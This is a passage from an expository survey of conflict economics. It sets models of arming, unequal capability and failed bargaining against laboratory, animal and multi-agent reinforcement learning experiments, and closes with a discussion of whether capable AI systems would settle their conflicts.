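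| Destruction | Price of arms | Predicted outcome | Predicted arms | Average arms | Players choosing to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on arms | 10 | Share | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| Depends on arms | 30 | Fight | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |
| Fixed | 10 | Fight | 5 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Fixed | 30 | Fight | 3 | 2.65 | 69% |

At the lower price, players were about half as likely to choose a fight when destruction depended on arms as when it was fixed. This is the predicted direction, but the two versions also differed in how much a fight destroyed. With average arms of about three units each, a fight destroyed around 60 dollars per round when destruction depended on arms and 10 when it was fixed. The result shows that very destructive fights deter people, but testing whether the link to arms matters in itself would take a comparison with a fixed loss of 60 dollars.

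People bought fewer arms in both versions when the price was higher, but they did not fight less. The higher price made fights more common when destruction depended on arms, as the model predicts, and made no clear difference when destruction was fixed. The cost of maintaining an armed peace seems to explain this better than Smith and colleagues' suggestion that cheap arms promote peace because people buy more of them and so make fights more destructive. The number of arms cancels out of their own condition for peace, and in the experiment it was unrelated to the choice to fight when destruction depended on arms. The researchers also rounded negative earnings up to zero, which happened about 30% of the time when arms were expensive. This made fighting less risky and may have contributed to the fighting.

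The theory predicted the directions of change more accurately than the amounts. Players bought about one unit more than predicted when destruction depended on arms and somewhat less than predicted when it was fixed. The average of 3.03 units in the first case is closer to theory than it looks, because both players buying three units is an equilibrium, as is both buying two. Tripling the price cut purchases by only about a third in both versions, so players spent roughly twice as much on arms as before.

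Research on people also commonly finds that conflict models predict the direction of an effect correctly but its size imperfectly. Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta (2017) report in *War and Conflict in Economics* that laboratory and field data often confirm the models' basic implications but also raise serious problems for the way economists build them.

### Weaker attacks in a simulated ecology

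Bejjani and colleagues varied the strength of attacks in their large simulation. An attack normally removes 10 health points, the most an agent can have, so it kills every agent in the 3-by-3 square in front of the attacker. The researchers compared this with attacks that removed 5 and 2.5 points. They ran each version four times, for two million steps, in an ocean world of 256 by 256 cells where agents could see their surroundings.

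In the main runs of this world, with attacks at full strength, about 4,200 agents were alive on average. An agent attacked on about 1.4% of steps and ate on about 54%, and every 100 attacks killed about 76 agents. Halving attack strength considerably reduced both attacks per agent and kills per attack. The population grew, and agents moved and ate more often. Reducing attack strength further, to a quarter of its full value, had smaller effects in the same directions.

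The attack threshold predicts this direction. At half strength, an attacker needs two hits to kill an agent at full health, and at quarter strength it needs four. Each kill takes more time away from foraging, and the victim has more chances to leave. A threshold could also explain why the second cut had less effect, because if most attacks are already unprofitable, weakening them further deters few more. But the experiment changed both the time a kill takes and its chance of success, so it can't separate their effects. Destruction of resources played no part, because a dead agent's resources stay on the ground for others to eat.

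In another comparison, newborn agents started with 1 health point instead of 5 and healed more slowly. Agents attacked less often under these conditions. The newborns' lower health did not make them easier to kill at the standard attack strength, because one hit kills even a healthy adult. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that these agents had to concentrate on foraging early in life to grow. If so, the result reflects the opportunity cost of attacking more than its effectiveness.

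These agents adapt by selection, not by reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps the same policy for life. A child inherits a copy of its parent's neural network with small random changes, so policies that leave more surviving offspring become more common. This makes the comparison with the economists' models looser in several ways.

Without a reward, there is no payoff to put into the formulas, so an experimenter would have to measure how many extra offspring a kill brings to calculate when it is worthwhile. Changing the strength of attacks also changes the population, and therefore scarcity, because when fewer agents die, more of them compete for a fixed total of biomass. Children appear directly behind their parents, so an agent's neighbours may often be relatives. Selection can favour sparing relatives, whereas the economists' agents care only about themselves. Repeating the experiment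 with a fixed number of reinforcement learners would remove all three complications.

### Fighters among cooperators

Effectiveness (m) can work against aggression when the aggressors are poor. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each interacts with its four neighbours every round. When two cooperators meet, each earns 1 unit. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns between 1 and 2 units, depending on the version, and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers added a third type of agent, the fighter, to this standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

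Any meeting with a fighter becomes a contest. In each round, every agent sets aside the same fraction of its accumulated resources and splits it among its contests as stakes. The Tullock function gives each side's chance of winning, and the winner takes the loser's stake. Fighters thus create nothing and live on what others produce. After the contests, all agents lose 10% of their resources.

With m at 0.45, fighters survived only if agents staked more than about 40% of their resources, because winning contests at lower stakes did not bring in enough. Fighters were most common at stakes of about 80%, where they made up more than 40% of the population when the temptation to defect was low. At still higher stakes their numbers fell, because they lost too much when defeated.

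When the exponent m rose above about 0.6, fighters died out whatever the stakes. (The paper calls this exponent γ, but it is unrelated to a learner's discount factor.) De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues explain that cooperators are richer on average, and a higher m favours the side with the larger stake. Suppose a fighter stakes 1 unit against a cooperator's 2. At an m of 0.45, the fighter wins 42% of the time and gains about 0.27 units on average. At 0.6 it gains about 0.19, at 1 it breaks even, and beyond that it loses. Fighters disappear well before the break-even point, presumably because a small average gain from contests can't match what cooperators earn from one another.

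The fighter model can't be used to test the guns-and-butter model's prediction that a higher m leads to more arming, even though this result seems to contradict it. Both models use the same contest success function, but in the guns-and-butter model, equally strong agents choose how much to arm. In the fighter model, the researchers fix the fraction staked, and only the number of fighters can change.

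The agents learn by imitation rather than from reward. After each round, an agent looks at a random neighbour and may copy its strategy, with a probability that rises with how much richer the neighbour is. An agent can't adopt a strategy that none of its neighbours uses, and it may copy one that isn't what made the neighbour rich. Imitation also makes fighting more beneficial. Taking 1 unit from a neighbour widens the wealth gap by 2 units, which makes the loser more likely to copy the winner. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for its own goods would count only the 1 unit it gained.

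### Predictions without a numerical test

The evidence on artificial agents shows at most that they attack less when attacks do less damage. Nobody appears to have tested with reinforcement learners how much arming is predicted to change with the cost of attack, the defender's advantage or the rate of destruction. The prediction that guarding rises and then falls as attacks become less costly also seems untested, as does the predicted level of guarding at which raids stop.

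The game that Smith and colleagues designed would suit reinforcement learners because it involves only one purchase and one choice, but its limit of five units of arms per player would need to be raised. With fixed destruction and a price of 10, the contested-pool formula gives nine units per player, so the limit hid most of the predicted response to price. Without that limit, tripling the price should reduce arming from nine units to three. If learners bought fewer arms at the higher price, as people did, that would confirm the predicted direction of the response, and a fall to a third would also confirm its predicted size.

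## How unequal capability matters

Most of the agents so far have been equally capable. In the guns-and-butter model, whether a more capable agent wins more fights and ends up richer than its rival depends on the kind of capability. Only greater fighting strength reliably helps it win. A larger endowment may bring it no gain over its rival, and higher productivity makes it lose more often than it wins.

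### A larger endowment

Suppose agent 1 has 140 units and agent 2 has 60. They are equally productive, and they fight over everything they grow. As before, each agent arms until the gain from one more unit equals its expected share of the lost output. Under the ratio form, one more unit raises agent 1's chance of winning by mp₁p₂/G₁, so

(mp₁p₂/G₁) × B = p₁, which gives G₁ = mp₂B

The same steps for agent 2 give G₂ = mp₁B. Dividing one by the other,

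G₁/G₂ = p₂/p₁ = (G₂/G₁)ᵐ

If agent 1 armed more than agent 2, the left side would be above 1 and the right side below 1. The two sides can match only if both agents arm equally, whatever their endowments. Since B is R₁ + R₂ − 2G,

G* = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(m + 1))

When m is 1, each agent arms with 50 units. The richer agent grows 90 units of goods and the poorer one grows 10, but each ends up with 50.

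Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because both agents fight over the same total output, and moving a unit from production to arming reduces that output by the same amount whichever agent does it. An agent's endowment therefore doesn't change what it gains or loses by arming. The richer agent could arm with 70 units, which would raise its chance of winning to 58%, but output would fall to 80, so it would expect only 47 units instead of 50. The richer agent puts 36% of its resource into arms, while the poorer one puts in 83%.

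An agent cannot arm with more than it owns, so the result holds only if R₂ is larger than G*. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas show, this means

R₂ > mR₁ / (m + 2)

When m is 1, the poorer agent needs more than a third of the richer agent's resource. When m is 3, it needs more than 60%. Below that limit, the poorer agent arms with everything it has and grows nothing. With m at 1, the richer agent's best reply is then √(R₂(R₁ + R₂)) − R₂, which gives these results:

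| Endowments | Arming, richer | Arming, poorer | Goods, richer | Goods, poorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 140 and 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 160 and 40 | 49.4 | 40 | 61.1 | 49.4 |
| 180 and 20 | 43.2 | 20 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 195 and 5 | 26.6 | 5 | 141.8 | 26.6 |

The richer agent now comes out ahead, but its relative advantage is much smaller than at the start. With an endowment nine times as large as the poorer agent's, it gets only about twice as many goods. Hirshleifer called this narrowing the weak form of the paradox.

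In the last three rows, the poorer agent also gets more than it could have grown in complete peace. An agent with 20 units gets 43 goods from the conflict, while the richer agent gets 93.5 instead of 180. Two equal agents would both gain from a reliable agreement to disarm and keep their own harvests, but an agent this poor would refuse such an agreement.

When m is high enough, conflict widens the gap between the richer and poorer agent instead of narrowing it. With endowments of 180 and 20, the richer agent gets about nine times as many goods as its rival when m is 3, the same ratio they started with. When m is 5, it gets 19 times as many. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) likewise says that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

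The paradox also depends on some of the model's simplifications. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a larger endowment improves an agent's chance of winning if agents dislike risk, or if each agent's contribution to production makes the other's more valuable. A standard reinforcement learner is risk-neutral, so the first exception shouldn't matter much. The second could matter in a game like Wolfpack, where agents earn more by hunting together.

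The outcome also depends on the agents fighting over everything. If they instead fight over a pool of 100 units and keep what they grow, with m and β at 1, each puts 25 units into arms. The agent that starts with 140 units ends up with 165 goods and the agent that starts with 60 ends up with 85, so the original gap of 80 remains.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) later tested the paradox on people. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, they ran 24 experiments with 279 people and compared their choices with both the equilibrium and full cooperation. The equilibrium fitted far better, although people tended to cooperate somewhat more than it predicts. They cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and by the sixteenth round they were cooperating more than they had on average. Durham and colleagues suggest that people were learning to cooperate. Other economists cite the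 results as support for the paradox.

The comparison with full cooperation is a loose test of the predicted amounts. In the example with 140 and 60 units, each side spends 50 units on arms in equilibrium and none under full cooperation. People who spent 35 would count as closer to equilibrium even though they were 30% below it.

Like the rest of the guns-and-butter model, the paradox appears to be untested on reinforcement learners. Unequal endowments would make a test more informative, because at an m of 1 the model's prediction would no longer match random choice. With endowments of 140 and 60, agents choosing at random would put averages of 70 and 30 into fighting, while the model still predicts 50 for both.

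### Higher productivity

Now give both agents 100 units, but let agent 1 grow β₁ goods from each unit and agent 2 grow β₂. A unit of arming costs agent 1 its share of β₁ goods instead of one, so the conditions become

β₁G₁ = mp₂B and β₂G₂ = mp₁B

Dividing them and using the ratio form again gives

(G₂/G₁)ᵐ⁺¹ = β₁/β₂

and therefore

p₁/p₂ = (β₂/β₁)^(m/(m+1))

If agent 1 is four times as productive and m is 1, the right side is the square root of one quarter, or one half, so agent 1 wins only a third of the time.

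Agent 1 loses because it gives up more goods to arm. With β₁ at 4 and β₂ at 1, each unit that agent 1 puts into arms could have produced four goods, while each unit from agent 2 could have produced only one. Agent 2 therefore has a comparative advantage in fighting, even though it is no better at it. Agent 1 arms with about 42 units and agent 2 with about 83. Agent 1 then grows 233 of the 250 goods they produce but ends up with only 83. In peace, agent 1 would have had 400 goods and agent 2 would have had 100.

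A higher m lowers the more productive agent's chance of winning. In the same example, it wins 39% of the time when m is 0.5 and 26% when m is 3. A wider productivity gap also lowers its chance, but only until the less productive agent runs out of resources. With equal endowments and m at 1, this happens when the gap reaches about 5.8 to 1. Beyond that, the more productive agent's chance of winning stays at 29%.

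Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of human history, the richest people were specialists in violence, such as kings and knights, or had power over them. They also argue that conflict weakens the incentive to innovate. In the model, if two equal agents each have an endowment of 100 units and one doubles its productivity, their joint output rises from 100 goods to 150. The more productive agent gets only 12 of the extra 50 goods, and its rival gets 38. If it had doubled its endowment instead, output would have risen by the same amount and it would have kept 25.

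When production is secure and the agents fight only over a pool of 100 goods, the more productive agent wins even less often, 20% of the time if it is four times as productive as the other. But it ends up much richer, with 404 goods against 164, because it keeps what it produces. An experimenter who recorded only who won the fights could not tell these two situations apart.

The models have no term for the capacity to learn, which can affect both productivity and fighting. An agent that learns to gather faster has more to lose by fighting, so the productivity result suggests it should fight less. In Gathering, however, agents with larger neural networks attacked more, apparently because aiming is harder to learn than picking apples.

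### Greater fighting strength

As the previous section showed, when one side has an advantage in fighting over a contested pool, both sides arm less. So unequal fights should use up fewer resources than equal ones. But they may also be harder to prevent, because the stronger side has less reason to accept an equal division.

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, tested this with a simple way out of a conflict. Two players compete for a prize worth 100. Before they spend anything, each says whether it would accept a fair coin flip to decide who gets the prize. If both accept, the coin settles it and they are bound by the result. If either refuses, they enter a contest in which player i's chance of winning is

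pᵢ = aᵢeᵢ / (a₁e₁ + a₂e₂)

where e is a player's spending and a is its fighting strength. In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, and each can expect to keep 100pᵢ² after its costs. The coin is worth 50 to each of them. The weaker player should therefore always accept it, while the stronger should refuse when p₁² is above one half. This happens when it is more than about 2.4 times as strong as its rival.

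The experimenters recruited 180 students, who played 30 rounds each. Pairs stayed together for 15 rounds, then everyone switched roles and got a new partner. Some pairs had strengths of 4 to 1 and others had strengths of 3 to 2:

| Strengths | Predicted spending, each | Stronger expects from a fight | Weaker expects from a fight | Predicted use of coin | Actual use of coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
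| 4 to 1 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 to 2 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 100% | 63% |

Closely matched players settled more often, as predicted, but the theory greatly overstated the difference. Part of the error was unavoidable, because predictions of 0% and 100% can be wrong in only one direction. The stronger player also had less at stake in the decision. In the 4-to-1 contest, it could expect only 14 more from fighting than from the coin, while the weaker player could expect 46 less. Weaker players mostly accepted the coin, and stronger players started most of the fights. As the rounds went on in the 4-to-1 pairs, stronger players refused the coin more often and weaker players less often.

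More unequal players fought more often but used up fewer points in each fight. Kimbrough and colleagues' figures imply that a fight used up about 65 points between near-equals and 40 between unequal players. Pairs who had the coin available wasted about 24 points per round on conflict at either level of inequality. An experimenter could therefore conclude that unequal strength makes conflict worse or milder, depending on whether they counted only fights or measured only spending per fight.

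### Attacking or yielding

In these contests, an agent chooses how much to spend. Animals and simulated agents often face a cruder choice between attacking and backing down, and backing down costs them something but less than losing a fight. Shuvaev, Amelchenko and colleagues (2023), in *A normative theory of social conflict*, worked out the best choice and compared it with the behaviour of mice. In their game, two agents choose at the same time, with these payoffs for each:

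| | Rival attacks | Rival defends |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | +1 for a win, −A for a loss | +1 |
| **Defend** | −α | 0 |

If both attack, the chance of winning depends on the difference between their strengths. The formula is the logistic one that Hirshleifer proposed, with fixed strength in place of arming. Attacking is always the better choice against a rival that defends. Against a rival that attacks, it is better only if the agent's chance of winning, p, satisfies

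p > (A − α) / (1 + A)

Shuvaev and colleagues found that the best policy is to attack any opponent that is weaker or equally strong, so the critical difference in strength is zero. This holds for most costs and most values of the parameter linking strength to winning.

Equal opponents are a special case because each wants to attack if the other will back down, but a fight is bad for both. Game theorists call this Chicken. It has several equilibria, and the researchers averaged over them. With the values they later estimated from mice, A at about 3 and α at about 0.3, the average strategy is to attack an equal opponent slightly more than half the time.

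The researchers paired male mice of equal weight in cages divided by a partition, which they removed for ten minutes a day. Most of the mice attacked at first, but within two or three days most pairs had a winner that kept attacking and a loser that kept defending. Each day after that, the researchers moved each loser to an unfamiliar winner's cage. The losers kept yielding and the winners kept attacking, although the new opponents were no longer matched by weight. After 20 days, the researchers paired winners with winners and losers with losers, and new winners and losers emerged within two days.

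A fixed rule based on true strength can't explain why evenly matched mice first fought and then stopped. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore assumed that each mouse has beliefs about its own and its opponent's strength and updates them after every encounter. They fitted this model to 52 mice and tested it on 82 others. The fitted costs again gave a critical difference of zero, so the mice acted roughly as they should have, given what they believed. This result is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction would be, because the researchers estimated the costs from the mice's own choices.

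The losers' beliefs could easily have been wrong. In this model, a mouse that defends against an attacker always loses the encounter, whatever its strength, so it learns little about whether it could have won a fight. A few early defeats can therefore keep a mouse submissive towards opponents it could beat. Shuvaev and colleagues call this stage of the experiment maladaptive.

The belief model predicted the mice's choices better than a simple reinforcement learner did, but that learner kept only one value for attacking and one for defending, whoever the opponent was. Most learners in simulated worlds can see whom they are facing, so the comparison provides little evidence about them.

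### Dominance among reinforcement learners

Equally strong agents can still learn to yield to each other. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six learners on a version of the game Chicken. In each episode the program paired the agents at random, and each agent saw only which opponent it faced. An agent that attacked a yielding opponent gained 5 points, and the opponent lost 2. If both yielded, neither gained anything, and if both attacked, each lost 10.

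The groups developed pecking orders. In each pair, one agent learned to attack and the other to yield, and these relationships usually formed a complete ranking. Who ended up on top was arbitrary, as one would expect from equal agents. The 300 trained groups settled on 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of those contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

Rachum and colleagues measured how differently the two members of a pair behaved but did not report how often both attacked. Such clashes must become rare, though, once one agent nearly always attacks and the other nearly always yields. If the agents couldn't tell each other apart and all played the same equilibrium strategy, each would attack with probability 5/13 (about 38%), and both would attack in about 15% of meetings.

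The hierarchy is better for the group but not for every member. At that mixed equilibrium, each agent loses about 0.8 points per meeting. In a settled hierarchy, a pair gains a combined 3 points per meeting, but the subordinate loses 2. It keeps yielding because it would lose 10 points by attacking a dominant agent.

To test whether recognition mattered, the researchers sometimes replaced an opponent's identity with a random one. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. In another experiment, they put trained agents into groups of beginners. Two trained agents were enough for the other four to reproduce most of the original ranking among themselves, with a median match of 80%. The trained agents passed on the ranking by punishing beginners that attacked agents ranked above them.

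All the agents in this experiment were equally capable, so it does not test a prediction about unequal capability. It does show that equally strong learners can stop fighting, as long as they can recognise one another. In early trials, Rachum and colleagues found that faster learning made the hierarchies unstable, with agents holding a rank for a while and then moving to another. To test the effect of real strength, an experimenter could let one agent win most of the clashes and see whether it rose to the top more often and how quickly its rivals began to yield. According to Rachum and colleagues, a study of people playing a similar game with unequal abilities found that hierarchies formed whether or not players knew each other's abilities at the start.

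### When a gap leads to fighting

Unequal capability therefore has no single effect on conflict. In the guns-and-butter examples, two equal agents spend a combined 100 units on arms. This total stays the same when endowments are split 140 to 60 and falls to 63 when they are split 180 to 20, but it rises to 125 when one agent is four times as productive as the other.

Whether the weaker side resists depends mainly on what it would lose by yielding. In the attack-or-defend game with A at 3, suppose the weaker agent has a 30% chance of winning. If it would lose 0.3 by yielding, roughly as the mice did, it does better to yield. If it would lose more than 1.8, it does better to fight back, although it will probably lose the fight. The poorer agent in the paradox of power arms so heavily because, under the ratio form, it would lose its whole harvest by yielding. Under the difference form, it might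 give up instead.

The stronger side can make yielding more attractive by sharing what it has. In a laboratory game by Akerlof, Li and Yeo, a few players, whom the researchers call lords, accumulated power. Other players accepted the lords' handouts rather than compete with them. When the researchers removed transfers, power no longer built up this way and inequality fell sharply.

We should expect strong players to start fights mainly where the available settlement ignores their strength. In the experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, a player four times as strong as its rival should refuse to settle by a fair coin toss, because fighting is worth 64 to it and the toss only 50. A weighted coin that gave it between a 64% and a 96% chance of the prize would be better for both players than fighting. The coin worked only because the players couldn't back out after losing the toss, and most simulated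 worlds have nothing to hold an agent to the result.

Agents must also be able to learn about the gap before it can prevent fights. The mice seemed to judge their opponents by behaviour rather than weight, so they had to fight to find out who was stronger. Learning agents would therefore probably fight more early in training and whenever new agents arrive. Fights may also continue indefinitely if agents can neither recognise past opponents nor see any sign of their strength.

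With three or more agents, strength can become a disadvantage. *Too Big to Prevail* predicted this effect in games where players form a coalition to win a prize but can renegotiate their shares afterwards, and confirmed it in a laboratory experiment. A strong partner can demand a larger share once the coalition has won, so weaker players have a reason to team up with each other instead. This effect can't arise in pairwise contests, so a learner that wins every one-on-one fight might still do badly in a larger group.

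## When agents settle, trade or respect property instead of fighting

Fighting usually destroys something, which makes it hard to explain why self-interested agents ever fight. Suppose two agents dispute a store of 100 units. Agent 1 would win a fight 60% of the time, and the fight would destroy 20 units. On average, agent 1 would get 48 units from fighting and agent 2 would get 32. Any division that gives agent 1 between 48 and 68 units leaves both better off than a fight would. If agent 1 takes 58, each gains 10 units.

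In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the failure to settle as the central puzzle about war. A leader may start a war expecting to gain more than they lose, but both sides would still have done better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. The lack of a police force to stop them explains why they can fight, but not why they pass up a deal that is better for both. The same puzzle arises for learners in a simulated world without courts.

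A lopsided contest leaves as much room for a deal as an even one, because the range of divisions that both agents prefer to fighting is as wide as the amount the fight would destroy. If agent 1 would win 90% of the time, any division that gives it between 72 and 92 units is better for both. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that an agent who knows its rival's strength should therefore concede as much as is needed to avoid a fight. Here agent 2 has to give up at least 72 units, but it can keep up to 28 instead of the 8 it would expect from fighting.

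Risk aversion is one reason to settle, but standard reinforcement learners lack it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give another reason, which is that goods may be worth more in combination. If one country wins all the disputed land and the inhabitants flee, the winner has too few workers for its land and the loser has too little land for its workers.

### Arming without fighting

Agents that settle still arm to improve their bargaining position. In the first example, suppose the agents always split the savings from peace equally. If each would win a fight half the time, agent 1 gets 50 units. If it arms enough to win 60% of the time, it gets 58 without fighting.

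In the earlier guns-and-butter example, agents that split the output saved by not fighting arm with 37.5 units instead of 50 when a fight would destroy 40% of output, and with about 17 when it would destroy 80%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a comparison of three bargaining rules in which agents armed less under rules that depended less on threats. They conclude that norms against threats could save resources even where no authority enforces those norms.

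Complete disarmament is harder to sustain. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, analyse two agents that choose at the same moment how much to arm and whether to attack. Suppose they have 140 and 60 units, half of what each produces is safe from seizure, and war destroys 40% of everything. Their model then gives these payoffs:

| Situation | Richer agent | Poorer agent |
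|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 140 | 60 |
| Both arm and fight | 57 | 33 |
| Only the poorer agent arms, then attacks | 42 | 78 |

Both prefer unarmed peace to war, but the poorer agent does better still by attacking an unarmed neighbour. The richer agent can remove this temptation by giving it about 26 units beforehand. The poorer agent then has 86 units in peace and would get slightly less by attacking, while the richer agent keeps 114, twice what it would expect from war. Such gifts fail if war destroys too little or too little output is safe, because even equally rich agents would then attack an unarmed rival.

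War is also an equilibrium in this model, since an agent that expects an attack should arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the agents can talk beforehand, which lets them coordinate on peace when it is stable. Learners that start from random behaviour and cannot communicate might end up in either equilibrium.

### Why settlement fails

Fearon argues that rational parties fail to settle mainly because they have private information and gain by misrepresenting it, or because they cannot commit to a deal.

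Suppose that agent 1 is either weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance. Agent 2 thinks the two are equally likely, and a fight would again destroy 20 of the 100 units. A strong agent 1 will accept no less than 64 units, and a weak one will accept 32. If agent 2 offers 64, it keeps 36 for certain. If it offers 32, half the time it keeps 68 and half the time it ends up in a fight worth 16 to it, for an average of 42. It should therefore make the lower offer, despite the even chance of a fight. A strong agent 1 could try to prevent the fight by saying that it is strong, but a weak one would say the same.

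Powell accepts that private information matters but thinks it explains long conflicts poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know a good deal about each other. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. Similarly, if the same reinforcement learning policies have met over millions of steps, hidden strength is a less convincing explanation for continued fighting than it is early in training.

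Uncertainty can prevent a lasting settlement even when neither side is hiding anything. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that proposes a division before a random shock makes the rebels stronger or weaker. Both sides see the shock and can still choose to fight. If a fight would destroy 20 of 100 units and the shock could raise either side's chance of winning to 70%, either side could end up expecting 56 units from fighting, so no division is safe against every shock. Taylor finds that the government guarantees peace when uncertainty is low but prefers to risk war when it is high.

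Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to keeping a promise later. Suppose two agents will dispute 100 units in each of two periods, which count equally. Agent 1 would win a fight now 80% of the time, but its chance will fall to 10% by the second period. A fight destroys 20% of the goods at stake, and the winner of a fight now keeps what survives from both periods. Agent 1 therefore expects 128 units from fighting now. If it waits, agent 2 will offer it only 8 units in the second period, which is all it could expect from fighting then. Even if agent 2 gave it all 100 units today, agent 1 would end up with only 108, so it attacks. Both agents would do better by dividing the goods 140 to 60 over the two periods. Agent 2 would promise this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

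According to Powell, large, rapid shifts in power like this one underlie several causes of war that seem different, including attacks on a rising rival and races to strike first. He argues that indivisible goods cause the same kind of problem. Two sides could toss a coin for a holy site, but the loser may prefer to fight unless the result is binding, as it was in the experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues.

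### When patience leads to war

In the earlier two-period model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, where patient agents are harder to deter, fighting can occur without private information or an expected shift in power. In this example, the agents are equally strong and have 200 units to divide in each period, m is 1, and a fight destroys 10% of the goods in both periods.

In the second period, if both agents are still present, each spends 45 units on arms, and then they settle and split the savings from peace. Each gets half the goods, or 100 units, and is left with 55. If they fought in the first period, the loser is gone, and the winner gets 180 units without having to arm.

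Now consider the first period, after both have bought their arms. Each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 90 units now and 90 in the second period. Settling is worth 100 now and 55 later. The agents multiply second-period goods by a number λ, which plays the same role as a learner's discount factor:

| Weight on the second period (λ) | Expected from fighting | Expected from settling |
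|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 108 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 135 | 127.5 |
| 1 | 180 | 155 |

The agents fight if λ, which measures how much they value the future, is above about 0.29. An impatient agent considers mainly the 10 units it would lose now by fighting, while a patient one also considers the resources it would spend later on arming against the same rival. The agents fight because they can't make an enforceable agreement not to arm in the second period. At a λ of 1, such an agreement would be worth 200 units to each, more than either fighting or armed peace.

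Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) first made the argument in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. It holds even if the loser of a fight survives, as long as defeat leaves the loser weak enough. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the idea on people in a laboratory in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. Open conflict became more likely as the future became more important, as the argument predicts.

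In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, the more agents value the future, the more the threat of later punishment deters them from attacking. In the earlier example, agents stayed unarmed for fear of permanent rearmament.

The two arguments make different assumptions about what happens to the loser. Suppose that in the two-period example the loser came back at full strength and the second-period goods were undamaged. The second period would then be worth 55 units whether or not the agents had fought, so the only effect of fighting would be to lose them 10 units in the first period. With many more periods, the loser could also retaliate. Patience therefore gives agents more reason to fight when victory removes a rival for good, but more reason to hold back when the rival will return and can retaliate.

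Gathering lies somewhere in between, because removal is temporary. Patient learners were more aggressive in that game, which suggests that the extra apples influenced them more than any risk of retaliation. An experimenter could separate these two effects by varying the removal time and the discount factor together. If the agents can remember who attacked them, patience should reduce attacks when removal is short and increase them when it lasts for the rest of the episode.

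### Would highly capable AI systems settle?

If fighting results from hidden information and broken promises, very capable AI systems might avoid it by solving both problems. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), argues that capability alone may not be enough to prevent conflict.

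AI systems might be able to avoid fighting in ways that people and states cannot. In the essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that an AI system could show a rival how strong it is and which promises it would keep by letting the rival inspect a copy of it. If full inspection would expose a weakness, copies of both systems could inspect each other and report back only what the two needed to reach a deal. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

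Clifton's first reason for doubt is that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design a trustworthy successor. Even systems that could do either might hold back if the work would give a rival time to gain a decisive lead. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to predict how they would behave in a fight without running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

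A more basic difficulty is that the ability to make binding commitments can itself cause conflict. In the first example, agent 1 should accept anything above 48 units and agent 2 anything above 32. But agent 1 might commit to taking no less than 60, and agent 2 to taking no less than 45. Either demand alone would leave the other agent better off than fighting, but together they total 105 units, which is more than the agents have to divide, so they fight. A stronger ability to commit would only make them more certain to carry out their threats.

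The best reply is that capable systems could make their commitments conditional. Each could bind itself to its demand unless the two demands clashed, and then both would switch to an agreed fallback. Clifton proposes something similar, and also cites a result that an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents that can conditionally disclose information and make commitments. So the optimists are probably right that such agents could avoid fighting. But the agents must still choose compatible fallbacks, possibly before either knows what the other has committed to, and nothing guarantees that they will.

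Agents also find it harder to settle when they dislike each other's success. Suppose each agent in the first example counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. The range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 20 units to about 7. If each counts the rival's gain as a full loss, only one division is acceptable, and neither agent gains by settling. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite by selecting the agents that do best relative to their opponents. Learners rewarded for finishing ahead of a rival, instead of for what they collect, should therefore fight more than the economists' models predict.

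### Trade and theft around a campfire

The reinforcement learners in most simulated worlds cannot inspect each other or sign a treaty, but some still find ways to exchange goods safely. The agents in the bartering study could do so only because the program completed each swap for them, but later learners did so without this help.

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four agents on a grid with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent earned 1 point per step for eating both foods together and 0.1 for eating only one. At night, agents lost up to 10 points per step unless they stood near a campfire in the middle. They could pick up food or put down half a unit at a time, but they had no way to attack, punish or make binding trades.

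For about 55,000 training iterations, the agents gathered food by day and did nothing useful at night. Then they learned to exchange food. In four of the first five runs, they formed two pairs. The partners stood a cell apart, each put down some food, and then they swapped places to collect each other's. This takes more steps than trading on one cell, but it gives an agent time to take its food back.

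The researchers tested whether the agents had learned to protect themselves by taking control of each one and trying to cheat its partner. The partner took its food back every time. The agents were less careful about outsiders. The researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs at least once, though some pairs refused to trade again that night after a theft.

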